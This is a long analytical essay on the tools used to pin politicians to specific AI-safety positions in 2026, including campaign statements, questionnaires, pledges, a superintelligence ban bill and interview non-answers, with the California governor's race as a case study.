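ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about superintelligence, asks British legislators to sign a short public statement. The *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls on Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise was in Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking their own government to keep it.

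The campaign passed 100 signers while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. By May 5, 2026, it had 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signers were split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at a little over 125.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and most signers came through them. Its British subscribers also sent legislators over 10,000 emails, but these produced only about five to ten signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature. The meetings look far more effective, though legislators who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who decline.

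Signing commits a legislator to very little. The statement specifies no duties, so a signer can still reject any particular AI bill, just as they could under the manifesto line. Refusing has even fewer consequences. ControlAI displays its supporters' names and faces, but a voter who doesn't find their MP there can't tell whether the MP refused or never received the request.

The group also advised on a 2026 amendment that would let the government order British data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs supported it, according to ControlAI. The group has also drafted a full bill and is looking for an MP to introduce it. Many of the roughly 46 MPs who signed the statement may like binding rules in general but not the shutdown power. Or some may not have been asked to support the amendment, since campaigns don't usually need a long list of names to put one forward. Of these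 MPs, only those who put their names to the amendment have taken a specific position.

### Public First Action's questionnaire

In February 2026 Public First Action, the nonprofit in the network that favors stronger safeguards, announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. It covered transparency, child protection, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The group said it wanted to find out where candidates stood and to make AI a standard campaign topic.

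How much a questionnaire reveals about candidates depends on the wording of its questions, not just their topics. Nearly everyone would say yes to "Do you support transparency in AI?", but "Would you vote for a federal AI law that stops states from requiring more than Congress does?" would separate supporters of the FRONTIER Act from supporters of the SAFE AI Act. Axios did not report the wording, how many candidates had replied, or any plan to publish the answers.

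Public First Action can use a candidate's answers without publishing them. Three super PACs are tied to the group, one for each party and one for both, so a candidate had reason to think that a good answer might bring money and a bad one might bring attack ads. In one quarter the group passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the one that backs Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But by early July it had backed candidates in only 11 races and planned to reach 50 to 60 by November, CNBC reported, so most candidates who filled in the form could expect nothing in return. The group could also look at voting records and sponsored bills, so it is hard to tell how much any answer counted.

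If the answers stay private, candidates are accountable to Public First Action but not to voters. Suppose a candidate promises in writing to support audits, wins, and then votes against them. The group would know and could publish the answer, but it might prefer to keep a working relationship with the new member. The candidate could also have told voters something different during the campaign.

Politicians also survey each other. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) asked its members about a Republican plan to override or freeze state AI laws through the annual defense bill, and announced that a supermajority opposed it. This gave the caucus a clear position on a provision Congress might soon vote on. But the announcement alone doesn't show what any particular member thinks, because a supermajority is not everyone.

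Other groups do more to make their surveys public. Citizens Union, a reform group in New York, tells state legislative candidates that their responses are one of several factors in deciding whom it prefers. AARP, which represents older Americans, prints candidates' replies under each question and limits each reply to 500 characters. That is enough space to name a bill, but the Social Security question in AARP's *2026 Delegate to the US House of Representatives Candidates* asks only how the candidate would "protect and strengthen" the program. A candidate can easily answer it without choosing between higher taxes and lower benefits.

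A general survey may not ask about AI. Ballotpedia's *Candidate Connection* requires answers to only two questions, one about the candidate's background and one about the policy areas they care most about. In New Hampshire, Citizens Count sends an issue survey to every candidate for state and federal office. Its *2026 Federal Candidate Survey* has 34 questions, including one on revising the Jones Act, a law about shipping between American ports, but none on AI. Technical subjects can evidently be included in a questionnaire, but only if someone decides they belong there.

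### Who answers

Vote Smart, a nonpartisan voter information group, has the longest record of asking candidates for their positions. Since the 1990s it has sent them a questionnaire on national issues, later renamed the Political Courage Test, and published the answers along with the names of those who refuse. In 1996 roughly 70% of congressional candidates replied, but by 2010 fewer than half did. Vote Smart blamed party leaders and consultants, who warned candidates that opponents would use their answers in attack ads. In 2008 it removed Senator John McCain from its own board because he had not completed the test. He still won the Republican nomination for president that year.

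Low response rates matter because the candidates who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates favor mandatory audits for frontier models. If 24 of them answer a safety group's questionnaire, and only 6 of the other 60 do, the group could truthfully announce that 80% of respondents want audits, twice the share among all candidates.

Voters can also learn from a candidate's silence. In this invented example, 70 candidates did not answer, and 16 of them, or 23%, favor audits. A voter who knows that a candidate received the form and did not answer should lower the estimated chance that the candidate favors audits from 40% to 23%. Voters can know this only if the group publishes the list of people it asked. Silence makes opposition more likely but doesn't prove it, since a candidate with a small staff may have missed the deadline.

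The political scientists Kerri Milita, John Barry Ryan and Elizabeth Simas studied how congressional candidates take positions. The title of their 2014 paper, *Nothing to Hide, Nowhere to Run, or Nothing to Lose*, lists three circumstances in which a candidate might as well be clear. On AI, a candidate whose district agrees with them has nothing to hide, Alex Bores had nowhere to run because the RAISE Act was on his record, and a long-shot challenger has nothing to lose. Most replies to a questionnaire will probably come from candidates like these, and fewer from a frontrunner in a close race with no record on AI, though that is often the candidate voters most need to hear from.

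Groups can use public statements to record the positions of candidates who don't answer questionnaires. Citizens Count searches newspapers and social media for the positions of candidates who ignore its survey. The Progressive Change Institute's *How Dems Ran 2026* uses no survey and collects quotations from the debates, ads, websites and speeches of 62 Democrats who won competitive races for Congress. Sixty of them had called for new limits on data centers, and 54 supported reining in or regulating large technology and AI companies. But "reining in or regulating" doesn't name a specific policy, so the count doesn't show how many of the 54 would vote for audits. Researchers who rely on public statements can't ask about what candidates left out, as they could with a questionnaire.

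### Written questions about science

ScienceDebate, a campaign that began in 2007 to get presidential candidates to discuss science, had more success getting replies. It wanted a televised debate but settled for written answers. Barack Obama and McCain answered 14 questions in 2008, Obama and Mitt Romney answered 14 in 2012, and Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were among those who answered 20 in 2016. The group published the answers side by side, and a blank space next to a rival's answer looks bad. A presidential nominee also has staff who can write about vaccines or nuclear power. A House candidate lacks such staff and gets less press attention.

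The answers were uneven because the questions were open-ended. When asked about climate change in 2016, Clinton promised half a billion solar panels by the end of her first term, which voters could have checked if she had won. Trump replied that much about the subject still needed investigating and suggested that limited money might be better spent on clean water or fighting malaria. Both replies would count equally in a response rate.

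Written questions let candidates consult experts before they answer, which is valuable on a technical subject. They also let staff write the answer, which may tell voters more about the campaign than about what the candidate understands. But a candidate who signs off on "yearly independent audits" is bound by those words no matter who drafted them, so staff authorship matters less for accountability than it seems.

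### The Taxpayer Protection Pledge

Pledges leave politicians less room to be vague than questionnaires do, because a politician must accept or reject a single text. The best-known American example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which Grover Norquist's group Americans for Tax Reform has circulated since 1986. Signers promise to oppose any increase in income tax rates for individuals or businesses, and any net cut in deductions and credits unless lower tax rates make up for it dollar for dollar. The group publishes the signers' names and treats the promise as binding for as long as they hold office.

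A pledge to oppose higher tax rates is strong partly because it is a promise to vote no. Members keep it until a bill that raises rates comes up, and then one vote shows whether they have broken it, whereas a promise to vote for audits can't be kept until a bill with audits reaches the floor.

For about two decades after 1990, almost no Republicans in Congress voted to raise income tax rates. This is consistent with anti-tax pledges having a strong effect, but that effect is hard to separate from the party's existing views, since people who dislike taxes are the most likely to sign. Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment with anonymous senators is better evidence that signing has an effect of its own.

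The pledge came under the most strain on January 1, 2013. Tax cuts from the Bush years had expired at midnight, and Congress voted that day to restore them for everyone except the highest earners, whose rate rose above its 2012 level. Eighty-five House Republicans and 40 Republican senators voted for the bill. Norquist ruled that they had kept the pledge because the old cuts had already expired, so the bill counted as a tax cut, though an ordinary taxpayer might have disagreed. Even a precise pledge needs someone to interpret it, and the sponsor's interpretation spared it from having to denounce much of the party.

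A pledge's wording can also protect policies that its signers dislike. In 2011 Senator Tom Coburn, a Republican from Oklahoma, tried to end a tax credit for ethanol, and Americans for Tax Reform objected that removing a credit without an equal tax cut would raise taxes. Most Republican senators eventually voted to end it anyway.

An AI pledge could commit candidates to voting against certain bills. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that lets states go further. The letter went to sitting senators, not candidates, but its last demand could easily become a pledge: "I will vote against any bill that stops states from adding to federal AI safety rules." A vote on the FRONTIER Act as introduced would immediately test that commitment.

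That pledge would have its own version of the ethanol problem. A signer would have to oppose any bill that overrode state laws, even one that required strict audits and licensing for every frontier developer and protected people better than all the state laws combined. A safer version might add "unless the bill requires independent audits before release", but people would then argue over whether a particular audit counts.

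Softer pledges avoid these problems by asking for less. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network asks candidates to support "sustainable annual increases" in federal money for cancer research. Congress sets that funding every year, so voters can regularly check whether members kept their word. But the passage includes no figure, so a tiny increase would presumably satisfy the pledge. The group does not endorse candidates or give to campaigns, so candidates who refuse risk little beyond the awkwardness of declining to support cancer research.

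### Threats in the last month of a campaign

On October 7, 2026, four weeks before the midterms, Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). By October a campaign has usually settled its message, and a candidate who committed would have had little time to explain the choice to voters.

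The threat's effect depends on whether candidates believed it. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC with the similar name, announced ads on the same day, but it chose its three targets because an industry super PAC had backed them. Curi's report doesn't mention any test of whether the three supported audits or any other duty. A candidate who read both announcements could reasonably have concluded that industry support was riskier than a vague position.

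Later results may make such threats more credible. By Gage's count, all five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in 2026 lost. But there were 470 House and Senate races that year, so a candidate who ignored the letter was unlikely to become a target. Two of the three October targets were also Republicans running in a bad year for their party, so their defeats are weak evidence that the ads worked.

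The super PAC's own goals are vague too. According to Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are*, it promises to support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules", and it can decide for itself what counts as meaningful. A group that punishes politicians for breaking a commitment needs to state that commitment at least as precisely as it wants them to.

Several groups have asked for commitments about money instead of policy. In April, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations publicly urged five Democratic House members, including Jimmy Gomez, to reject Leading the Future's endorsement, according to the project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). Candidates can't stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf, but they can say they don't want it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further, pledging to take no money from AI interests and urging other candidates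 to do the same, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*.

These commitments are easy to check, because reporters can look for a public statement and campaign filings show direct donations. But the commitments don't reveal how anyone would vote. Two candidates could refuse the industry's money and still disagree about whether to audit frontier models, license them or stop their development.

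### Voter guides and the sponsor's view of a good answer

The *Voter Guide* from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes how technology companies design their products, offers five questions for voters to ask candidates before the 2026 midterms, with advice on judging the replies. The topics include lost jobs, data centers, chatbots used by children, companies' responsibility for harm, and the general lack of regulation, which is the closest the list comes to frontier safety.

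The guide sorts candidates' replies into green, yellow and red. A green candidate understands the problem, has "actionable solutions" and puts the public interest first. A yellow one is aware of the problem but may not understand the solutions. A red one dismisses the problem and may be repeating the AI industry's views. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 scorecard used the same colors but gave green to any specific proposal, without judging whether it was good.

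A candidate with a detailed plan to override state laws and require only disclosure could have earned green in 2024 but might well earn yellow or red under the newer guide. The newer ratings therefore combine how specific an answer is with whether the sponsor likes it. That may suit voters who share the sponsor's aims, but those who mainly want to know what a candidate would do have to ignore the colors and write down the answer.

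The Center for Humane Technology also publishes *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide that advises campaigns on how to talk about the same five subjects. It could help a candidate who has never thought about AI arrive at a real proposal, but it also lets candidates learn what a green answer sounds like without having decided anything. The best defense against a rehearsed answer is a follow-up question the guide doesn't cover, such as which pending bill the candidate would vote for.

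A candidate's answer to a voter at a town hall usually goes unrecorded, and without a record nobody can hold the candidate to it two years later. A candidate who refuses to answer annoys only that voter, or perhaps the others in the room. The Center for Humane Technology tells voters how to assess the answers they hear, and refers those who want to compare congressional candidates to another website.

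### When the answer is a co-sponsorship

The most precise question anyone can ask a sitting legislator is whether they support a named bill. In August 2026, Axios asked possible presidential contenders about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines, which left them many ways to avoid a clear answer. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to put the call into law, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23.

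A member of either chamber can now answer by co-sponsoring the bill. Congress records who co-sponsors, when they sign on and whether they later withdraw, so no advocacy group has to collect the answers or decide whether to publish them. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress* asks people to tell their representatives to support the bill.

Co-sponsoring covers several decisions at once, as the summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, makes clear. The bill would:

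- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and a review process in place
- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems and enforce the ban
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence

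A senator cannot co-sponsor the pause without also co-sponsoring the prison terms. Refusal to co-sponsor is therefore much less informative than agreement. A senator who refuses might oppose the whole idea, object to one clause, or prefer a milder bill, such as the one that would require audits.

The bill's definition gives a careful member another reason to hesitate. The sponsors' summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press described the first test as exceeding human ability and did not mention matching it (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A model that equals people at many kinds of office work but surpasses them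 at few might be banned under the summary's wording and legal under the AP's. Some existing models arguably come close to the lower bar. Co-sponsors have endorsed a text whose scope a court or the new agency would have to settle.

Supporting the bill was also safer than it looked because, according to Cappelletti, it was unlikely to pass a Congress where Republicans struggled to agree on much weaker rules. A member could sign to please voters who fear AI without expecting the bill to become law. Still, signing could attract attack ads from the industry's super PACs. Some of the bill's outside supporters took a different risk because they work at the companies it would restrain. They included a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke for himself and not his employer.

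Only members of Congress can answer this way, which excludes governors such as Gavin Newsom and Josh Shapiro, as well as Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. It also excluded Abdul El-Sayed, who was still a candidate when the bill came out, although his platform resembled it more than almost anyone's. People outside Congress can promise to co-sponsor or vote for the bill if elected, which is nearly as specific.

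The bill and its list of co-sponsors will expire with the current Congress in January 2027. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce it, members will have to sign on again, and Democrats will control both chambers. If a senator co-sponsored the bill when it was hopeless but doesn't sign on when it might get a hearing, voters will have learned something useful about that senator.

### How the tools compare

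| Tool | What it asks for | Who can answer | Cost of refusing | Are answers public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action's questionnaire | Views on six AI topics | Candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general | Perhaps the network's money | No plan announced at launch |
| Guardrails Action's letter | A commitment to safety regulations | Politicians seeking election | A threat of organized opposition | Only if the politician makes the commitment in public |
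| Voter guide with five questions | A reply to one voter | Any candidate | One voter's disapproval | Rarely |
| Statement for British parliamentarians | Support for binding regulation | Members of UK legislatures | Almost nothing | Yes, for those who sign |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Support for one text | Members of Congress | Pressure from petitioners | Yes |
| Political Courage Test | Positions on many national issues | Candidates | A published refusal | Yes |
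| Taxpayer Protection Pledge | A promise to oppose higher income tax rates | Candidates and officeholders | Trouble in a Republican primary | Yes |
| ScienceDebate's questions | Short essays on science policy | Presidential candidates | A blank beside a rival's answer | Yes |

The tax pledge is the only tool in the table with a precise text, a public list and a serious penalty. It took years to develop these, and one party's voters already agreed with it. Support for AI rules and disagreement about which rules to adopt both cross party lines, so neither party's primary voters are ready to enforce an AI pledge in the same way.

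### Who pays for the question

News of Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action came in the same week as the questionnaire. The group can't spend the money on elections but can use it for education and public awareness, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, and a questionnaire might well count as education. Even if none of Anthropic's money paid for the questionnaire, a large restricted gift frees the group's other donations for other uses.

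This doesn't show that Anthropic shaped the questions, and the company has publicly supported rules that would bind it. But the questionnaire may have left out topics its funders would dislike. Axios's list of topics doesn't include halting frontier development, compulsory audits or liability when a model causes harm, although the national security questions may have touched on them. A candidate who wanted a ban on superintelligence might have found no place on the form to say so. Any omission could equally reflect the group's own moderate politics or a guess about what candidates would answer.

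Groups without company money also take positions on AI policy. The Center for Humane Technology calls itself a nonpartisan educator, and it may well treat the two parties alike, but it isn't neutral about AI policy. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did ControlAI and the Tech Oversight Project. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes it hard to sort sponsors into supporters and opponents of the industry.

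A questionnaire's sponsor can reduce suspicion by publishing the exact wording, the list of recipients and every reply in full. Readers can then discount a leading question or notice a missing one. Rival groups could also write a questionnaire together. If Public First and Leading the Future agreed on the wording of a question about state laws, a candidate would find it hard to dismiss it as a trap and would have to give both groups the same answer.

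## Interviews and reported non-answers

Interviews reach some of the politicians who rarely fill in questionnaires, such as frontrunners with no record on AI, because a reporter can ask a question in person and then ask it again. But most politicians know how to reply without answering, and many listeners don't notice.

### How a question turns into an evasive reply

An interview question such as "Would you vote for the FRONTIER Act?" calls for a yes, a no or an explanation of what the vote would depend on. The politician has a second or two to consider the consequences of each. A yes might anger people who want to keep their state's laws, a no might sound careless about catastrophic risk, and "I haven't read it" might sound unprepared. Janet Bavelas and colleagues argued in *Equivocal Communication* (1990) that people equivocate mainly in situations like this, where every direct answer has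 a bad consequence. They held that the situation explains evasion better than the speaker's character does.

Steven Clayman's *Answers and Evasions* (2001) describes how politicians avoid questions in news interviews. Some resist a question openly, for example by asking permission to make another point first. Others hide the change of subject by repeating a few of the interviewer's words, so that what follows sounds like an answer. A candidate asked about auditing AI companies might begin, "On AI companies, what matters is that we beat China."

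The interviewer then decides whether to press. In 1997 the BBC's Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former home secretary, about a dozen times whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. Howard never said yes or no, and his evasion was obvious to viewers. Few interviewers go that far, because time is short and the politician may turn down the next invitation. In a written story, the reporter has to reduce the exchange to a phrase such as "would not commit", and readers may never see the exact question.

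### Thirty ways of not replying

Peter Bull and Kate Mayer (1993), in *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews*, studied eight television interviews from the 1987 British general election, four with Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, and four with Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader. Thatcher replied to 37% of the questions and Kinnock to 39%. Bull later found that Princess Diana replied to 78% in her 1995 BBC interview, so being interviewed on television does not by itself explain the politicians' low rates.

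Bull and Mayer identified 30 ways of not replying and grouped them into 11 types. The table gives an invented example of each, all in reply to the question "Would you vote to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers?"

| Type of non-reply | Invented example | A useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | "What families here talk about is rent." | Repeat the question |
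| Acknowledges it without answering | "I'm glad you raised that. Our companies lead the world." | "Should those companies have to undergo audits?" |
| Questions the question | "What do you mean by independent?" | Give a definition and ask again |
| Attacks the question | "That's a false choice between safety and growth." | "Which audit bill would avoid that choice?" |
| Attacks the interviewer | "Your network has been scaring people about AI for months." | Repeat the question |
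| Declines to answer | "I won't commit to a bill I haven't seen." | "What would it have to contain?" |
| Makes a political point | "My opponent takes money from the AI industry." | "Would you vote for audits that the industry opposes?" |
| Gives an incomplete answer | "They should certainly publish their safety plans." | "Should anyone outside the company check them?" |
| Repeats an earlier answer | "As I said, we need guardrails." | "Is a yearly audit one of them?" |
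| Claims to have answered already | "I've been very clear about this." | "Was that a yes or a no?" |
| Apologizes | "I'm sorry, I can't help you there." | "When will you have a position?" |

Making a political point was the most common type of non-answer for both leaders. Some of the other types are reasonable. A candidate who asks what "independent" means may understand the subject better than the interviewer, since audits differ in what they check. A candidate who declines to answer is at least open about it, and voters can see that the question went unanswered.

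The typology covers only whether the politician gave the information requested. A politician who says "yes" to "Do you support guardrails on AI?" has replied fully without taking a specific position. A low reply rate can also mean that the interviewer asked harder questions, so comparing two candidates' rates is fair only if they faced similar questions.

### What listeners notice

In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Todd Rogers and Michael Norton reported four experiments testing whether audiences notice when a speaker answers a different question. They used recordings of a staged political debate in which a politician gave the same answer about health care each time. Different viewers heard that answer after a question about health care, illegal drug use or the war on terror.

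Viewers often failed to notice the dodge when a speaker answered a question about drugs by talking about health care, because the topics are close enough for the answer to sound relevant. They noticed far more often when the question was about terrorism. Rogers and Norton argued that debate viewers are mostly deciding whether they like the speaker, so they notice a mismatch only when it is glaring.

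Viewers caught more dodges when Rogers and Norton told them to judge whether the answers were relevant, and when the text of the question stayed on the screen while the politician spoke. Viewers who detected a dodge rated the speaker more negatively. In another of the experiments, a speaker who fluently answered a similar question got better ratings than one who haltingly answered the actual question. A candidate who is honestly working through a hard choice about AI rules could therefore look worse than one who has memorized a speech on a related subject.

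Dodges about AI are probably harder to catch than dodges about health care. If an interviewer asks about mandatory audits and a politician replies about transparency, most people probably think the reply is on the same subject. They would more easily notice a dodge if the reply were about electricity prices. No one has tested this with AI questions, but news outlets can easily make dodges more noticeable. A broadcaster can leave the question on the screen, and a newspaper can print it above the reply.

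Party loyalty also affects whether viewers notice evasion. In *Truth Bias and Partisan Bias in Political Deception Detection*, David Clementson (2018) showed 618 American partisans a news interview in which a politician either answered every question or evaded one. He labeled the politician a Democrat for some viewers and a Republican for others. Viewers tended to believe that the politician had answered. They judged their own party's politician accurately when he answered but missed it when he evaded. Supporters of the other party noticed the evasion but also tended to see one when there was none. A report that a candidate evaded a question about AI may therefore mostly confirm what the candidate's opponents already believed.

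### Software that labels unclear answers

Software can read thousands of transcripts and isn't partisan in the ordinary sense. In *"I Never Said That"*, Konstantinos Thomas and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for training and testing such tools from questions and answers in interviews with US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, which lets a politician pick the easiest, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split these into single questions. Human annotators then labeled each answer.

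The labels have two levels. At the upper level, an answer is a clear reply, a clear non-reply or ambivalent, meaning it can be read in more than one way. The lower level has nine finer labels, including dodging, deflection, partial answers and claims of ignorance. Several resemble Bull and Mayer's types.

The collection became the basis of CLARITY, a 2026 contest in SemEval, a yearly series that tests language software on shared data. The contest drew 124 registered teams and ranked their systems by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, this score combines the share of the system's uses of the label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. It then averages across labels, counting rare ones as much as common ones. The top score was 0.89 on the three upper-level labels and 0.68 on the nine finer ones, and the latter only matched the organizers' best baseline. Software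 could tell fairly well whether a president had answered, but was much less reliable at identifying how he had avoided answering. Language models have improved quickly since the contest, and newer ones may well score higher.

Even an accurate tool for detecting evasive answers can make damaging mistakes. Suppose a newsroom runs one on 200 campaign answers about AI, 60 of which are evasive. If the tool finds 90% of the evasive answers, and 90% of the answers it flags are evasive, it will correctly flag 54 answers and wrongly flag six. Publishing those six would falsely accuse candidates of evasion, so a person should read every flagged answer first.

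The labels, like Bull and Mayer's types, don't measure how specific an answer is. Reporters could still use such a tool to find AI questions that a candidate has never answered and ask them again.

### Becerra and Hilton on Newsom's requirements

The 2026 race for governor of California shows how a reported non-answer works. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, he wanted to require outside evaluations of AI systems and independent reviews to verify the safety plans that companies already had to write. Developers would need a "kill switch" to shut off certain programs in an emergency. They would also have to report more kinds of incident, including losing control of a model.

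Newsom's successor would decide what became of these ideas, and the candidates were Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, and Steve Hilton, a Republican. Later that day, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that the outlet had asked both men what they would do about AI risks. Both thought the technology warranted more regulation, but neither had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two of the requirements in Newsom's announcement.

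The story's headline said that neither candidate "will commit", which suggests that someone asked for a commitment and was refused. Its opening sentence said only that neither "has committed", which describes a gap in the record. CalMatters published its report on the order shortly after 8 a.m. in California, and a local paper was carrying the story about the candidates before 2 p.m. Neither man could have studied the order for long, though the kill switch had been publicly debated since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

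Becerra had taken positions on related questions. His campaign website promised an independent audit of every AI system that a state agency deploys, and StateScoop reported that he also wanted stronger enforcement of California's AI safety laws. He thus promised outside audits of the AI systems that the state uses before he committed to outside checks on the companies that build frontier models. Hilton's remark that AI needed more regulation is harder to interpret because, according to StateScoop, he had centered his campaign on less regulation and argued that bureaucracy was stifling the technology industry. He would have had to explain which AI rules he would exempt from that position.

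Becerra was cautious about much more than AI. CalMatters reported that he would not say how many homes he would deliver, and that he was considering public ownership of shares in AI companies but had not committed to it. He regarded this as careful. He had little reason to take risks, since a University of California, Berkeley poll cited by CALÓ News put him ahead of Hilton by 55% to 37%. Hilton promised gasoline at $3 a gallon and electricity bills cut in half, according to CalMatters, so his lack of commitment on AI did not come from a general reluctance to make promises.

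Becerra and Hilton met in one scheduled debate, on September 30. According to L.A. TACO's *Becerra Vs. Hilton* (2026), the moderators' AI question was whether the candidates would try to pass legislation to limit the growth of data centers. Becerra replied, "Yeah, of course", then said he would work with communities to decide whether a particular center was good for them. He answered the question, but the second part of his reply left open how much he would limit that growth.

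Becerra became much more specific after he won. Newsom's administration published its recommendations on November 18, and Becerra called them a starting point. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Becerra intended to move quickly with the Legislature to write several duties into law. The table compares his list with what came before it.

| Newsom's order, September | Recommendations, November | Becerra, after the election |
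|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of AI systems | Independent safety testing during training, development and deployment | Not named separately |
| Independent verification of safety plans | Independent verification at every stage | "independent verification" |
| A kill switch built by the developer | State power to order an immediate shutdown | "real shutdown authority" |
| Reports on a wider range of incidents | Expanded incident reporting | "full incident reporting" |
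| Not among the four requirements | State power to cap recursive self-improvement | Not named |

Becerra's list names duties, and he also gave a rough date. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that he would act quickly on taking office in January. "Independent verification" could mean testing the models themselves or only checking a company's plan, and he has not endorsed the cap on recursive self-improvement.

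Becerra had not opposed anything in September, so it would be unfair to call this a reversal. The details he endorsed did not exist until November 18. The agencies' deadline was November 16, nearly two weeks after the election, so a candidate who honestly wanted to see the recommendations first would have had to wait until after the vote. But Becerra could have said in September that he supported independent verification in principle and would settle the details later. He did roughly that in November, when it could no longer help voters choose between him and Hilton.

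Becerra could next be asked whether he would call a special session and whether he would sign Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which would set safety standards and make safety evaluations mandatory. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would like them passed in a special session so they could take effect at once. The new Legislature takes office on December 7, so Becerra will more likely be the one to decide whether to call that session. Wolffe asked Becerra's spokesperson for comment and had no immediate response.

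### Why an existing proposal makes a better question

Almost any reply counts as an answer to "What would you do about AI?" A candidate can talk about jobs, schools or China, and a reporter can't fairly call it a dodge. A question about a specific proposal narrows the possible answers to support, opposition, support with changes and no decision yet. If the candidate says anything else, the reporter can name what the candidate avoided.

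A proposal also gives everyone the same thing to discuss. Two candidates who both want "more regulation", as Becerra and Hilton did, may disagree when asked whether outsiders should verify a company's safety plan. The reporter needs less expertise, because the proposal already specifies the duty and some of the definitions. Readers can look up the proposal and compare a later vote or signature with the candidate's reply.

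However, a candidate's answer can also depend on who made the proposal. A Republican who endorsed Newsom's order two months before an election would have been praising a Democratic governor, so Hilton had a reason to hold back even if he liked every item in it. A reporter can avoid this by leaving out the name and asking about the policy itself, as in "Would you sign a bill that makes AI developers have outsiders check their safety plans? If not, what would you change?" The second question lets a candidate with reservations explain them.

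The proposal under discussion may also leave out what matters most to some voters. Newsom's four requirements did not include licensing or a halt to frontier research. A candidate who favored either could have said no to the order because it was too weak, and a story that reported only the "no" would have grouped that candidate with the industry's defenders. Reporters can avoid most of this confusion by asking candidates to explain their answers.

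### What publishing a refusal achieves

Publishing a non-answer, like publishing a list of candidates who ignored a questionnaire, lets voters know that someone asked. It also gives opponents a line of attack and the candidate a reason to settle on a position before the next interview. In California it created a dated record, so anyone can see that Becerra was uncommitted on September 18 and had a list of duties by late November. It is impossible to tell whether the story prompted the change, since he also had Newsom's report to react to and the election was over.

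A missed deadline is the weakest kind of reported non-answer. Becerra's spokesperson did not reply the day Newsom spoke, but the office may only have been busy with the transition. Missing replies to Axios's August survey were hard to interpret for the same reason. Reporters could solve much of this by printing the question, the date they sent it and the time they allowed, and by updating the story when a reply arrives. A candidate who hasn't replied after two weeks and three reminders is more likely to be avoiding the question than one who had only an afternoon.

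Yes-or-no questions can also misstate a technical choice. "Do you support a kill switch for AI?" might refer to a shutdown mechanism that the developer must build or to a state power to order a shutdown, and Newsom's proposals moved from one to the other in two months. Neither would do much about a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. A well-informed candidate might reasonably reply that it depends on the model, which a reporter could easily shorten to "declined to say" in a brief article. It is fairer to judge the reply by whether the candidate goes on to say what it depends on.

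Most campaign reporters cover housing, gas prices and crime as well as AI, and few have time to learn how an audit differs from a disclosure rule. A reporter who doesn't know the difference will accept "I support transparency and accountability" as an answer to a question about audits. Editors can pair a political reporter with a colleague who covers technology, or prepare two follow-up questions in advance. One can be which bill the candidate would vote for, which takes almost no expertise to ask. A candidate who can't name one may still have sound views, but the reporter can report that the position is not yet specific.

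## Debates and candidate forums

Xavier Becerra and Steve Hilton had one scheduled debate, while many opposing candidates in 2026 had none. In a debate, both candidates face the same question on the same evening, and each has good reason to point out the other's evasions. But both candidates have to attend, and someone has to ask about AI.

### Why so many races had no debate

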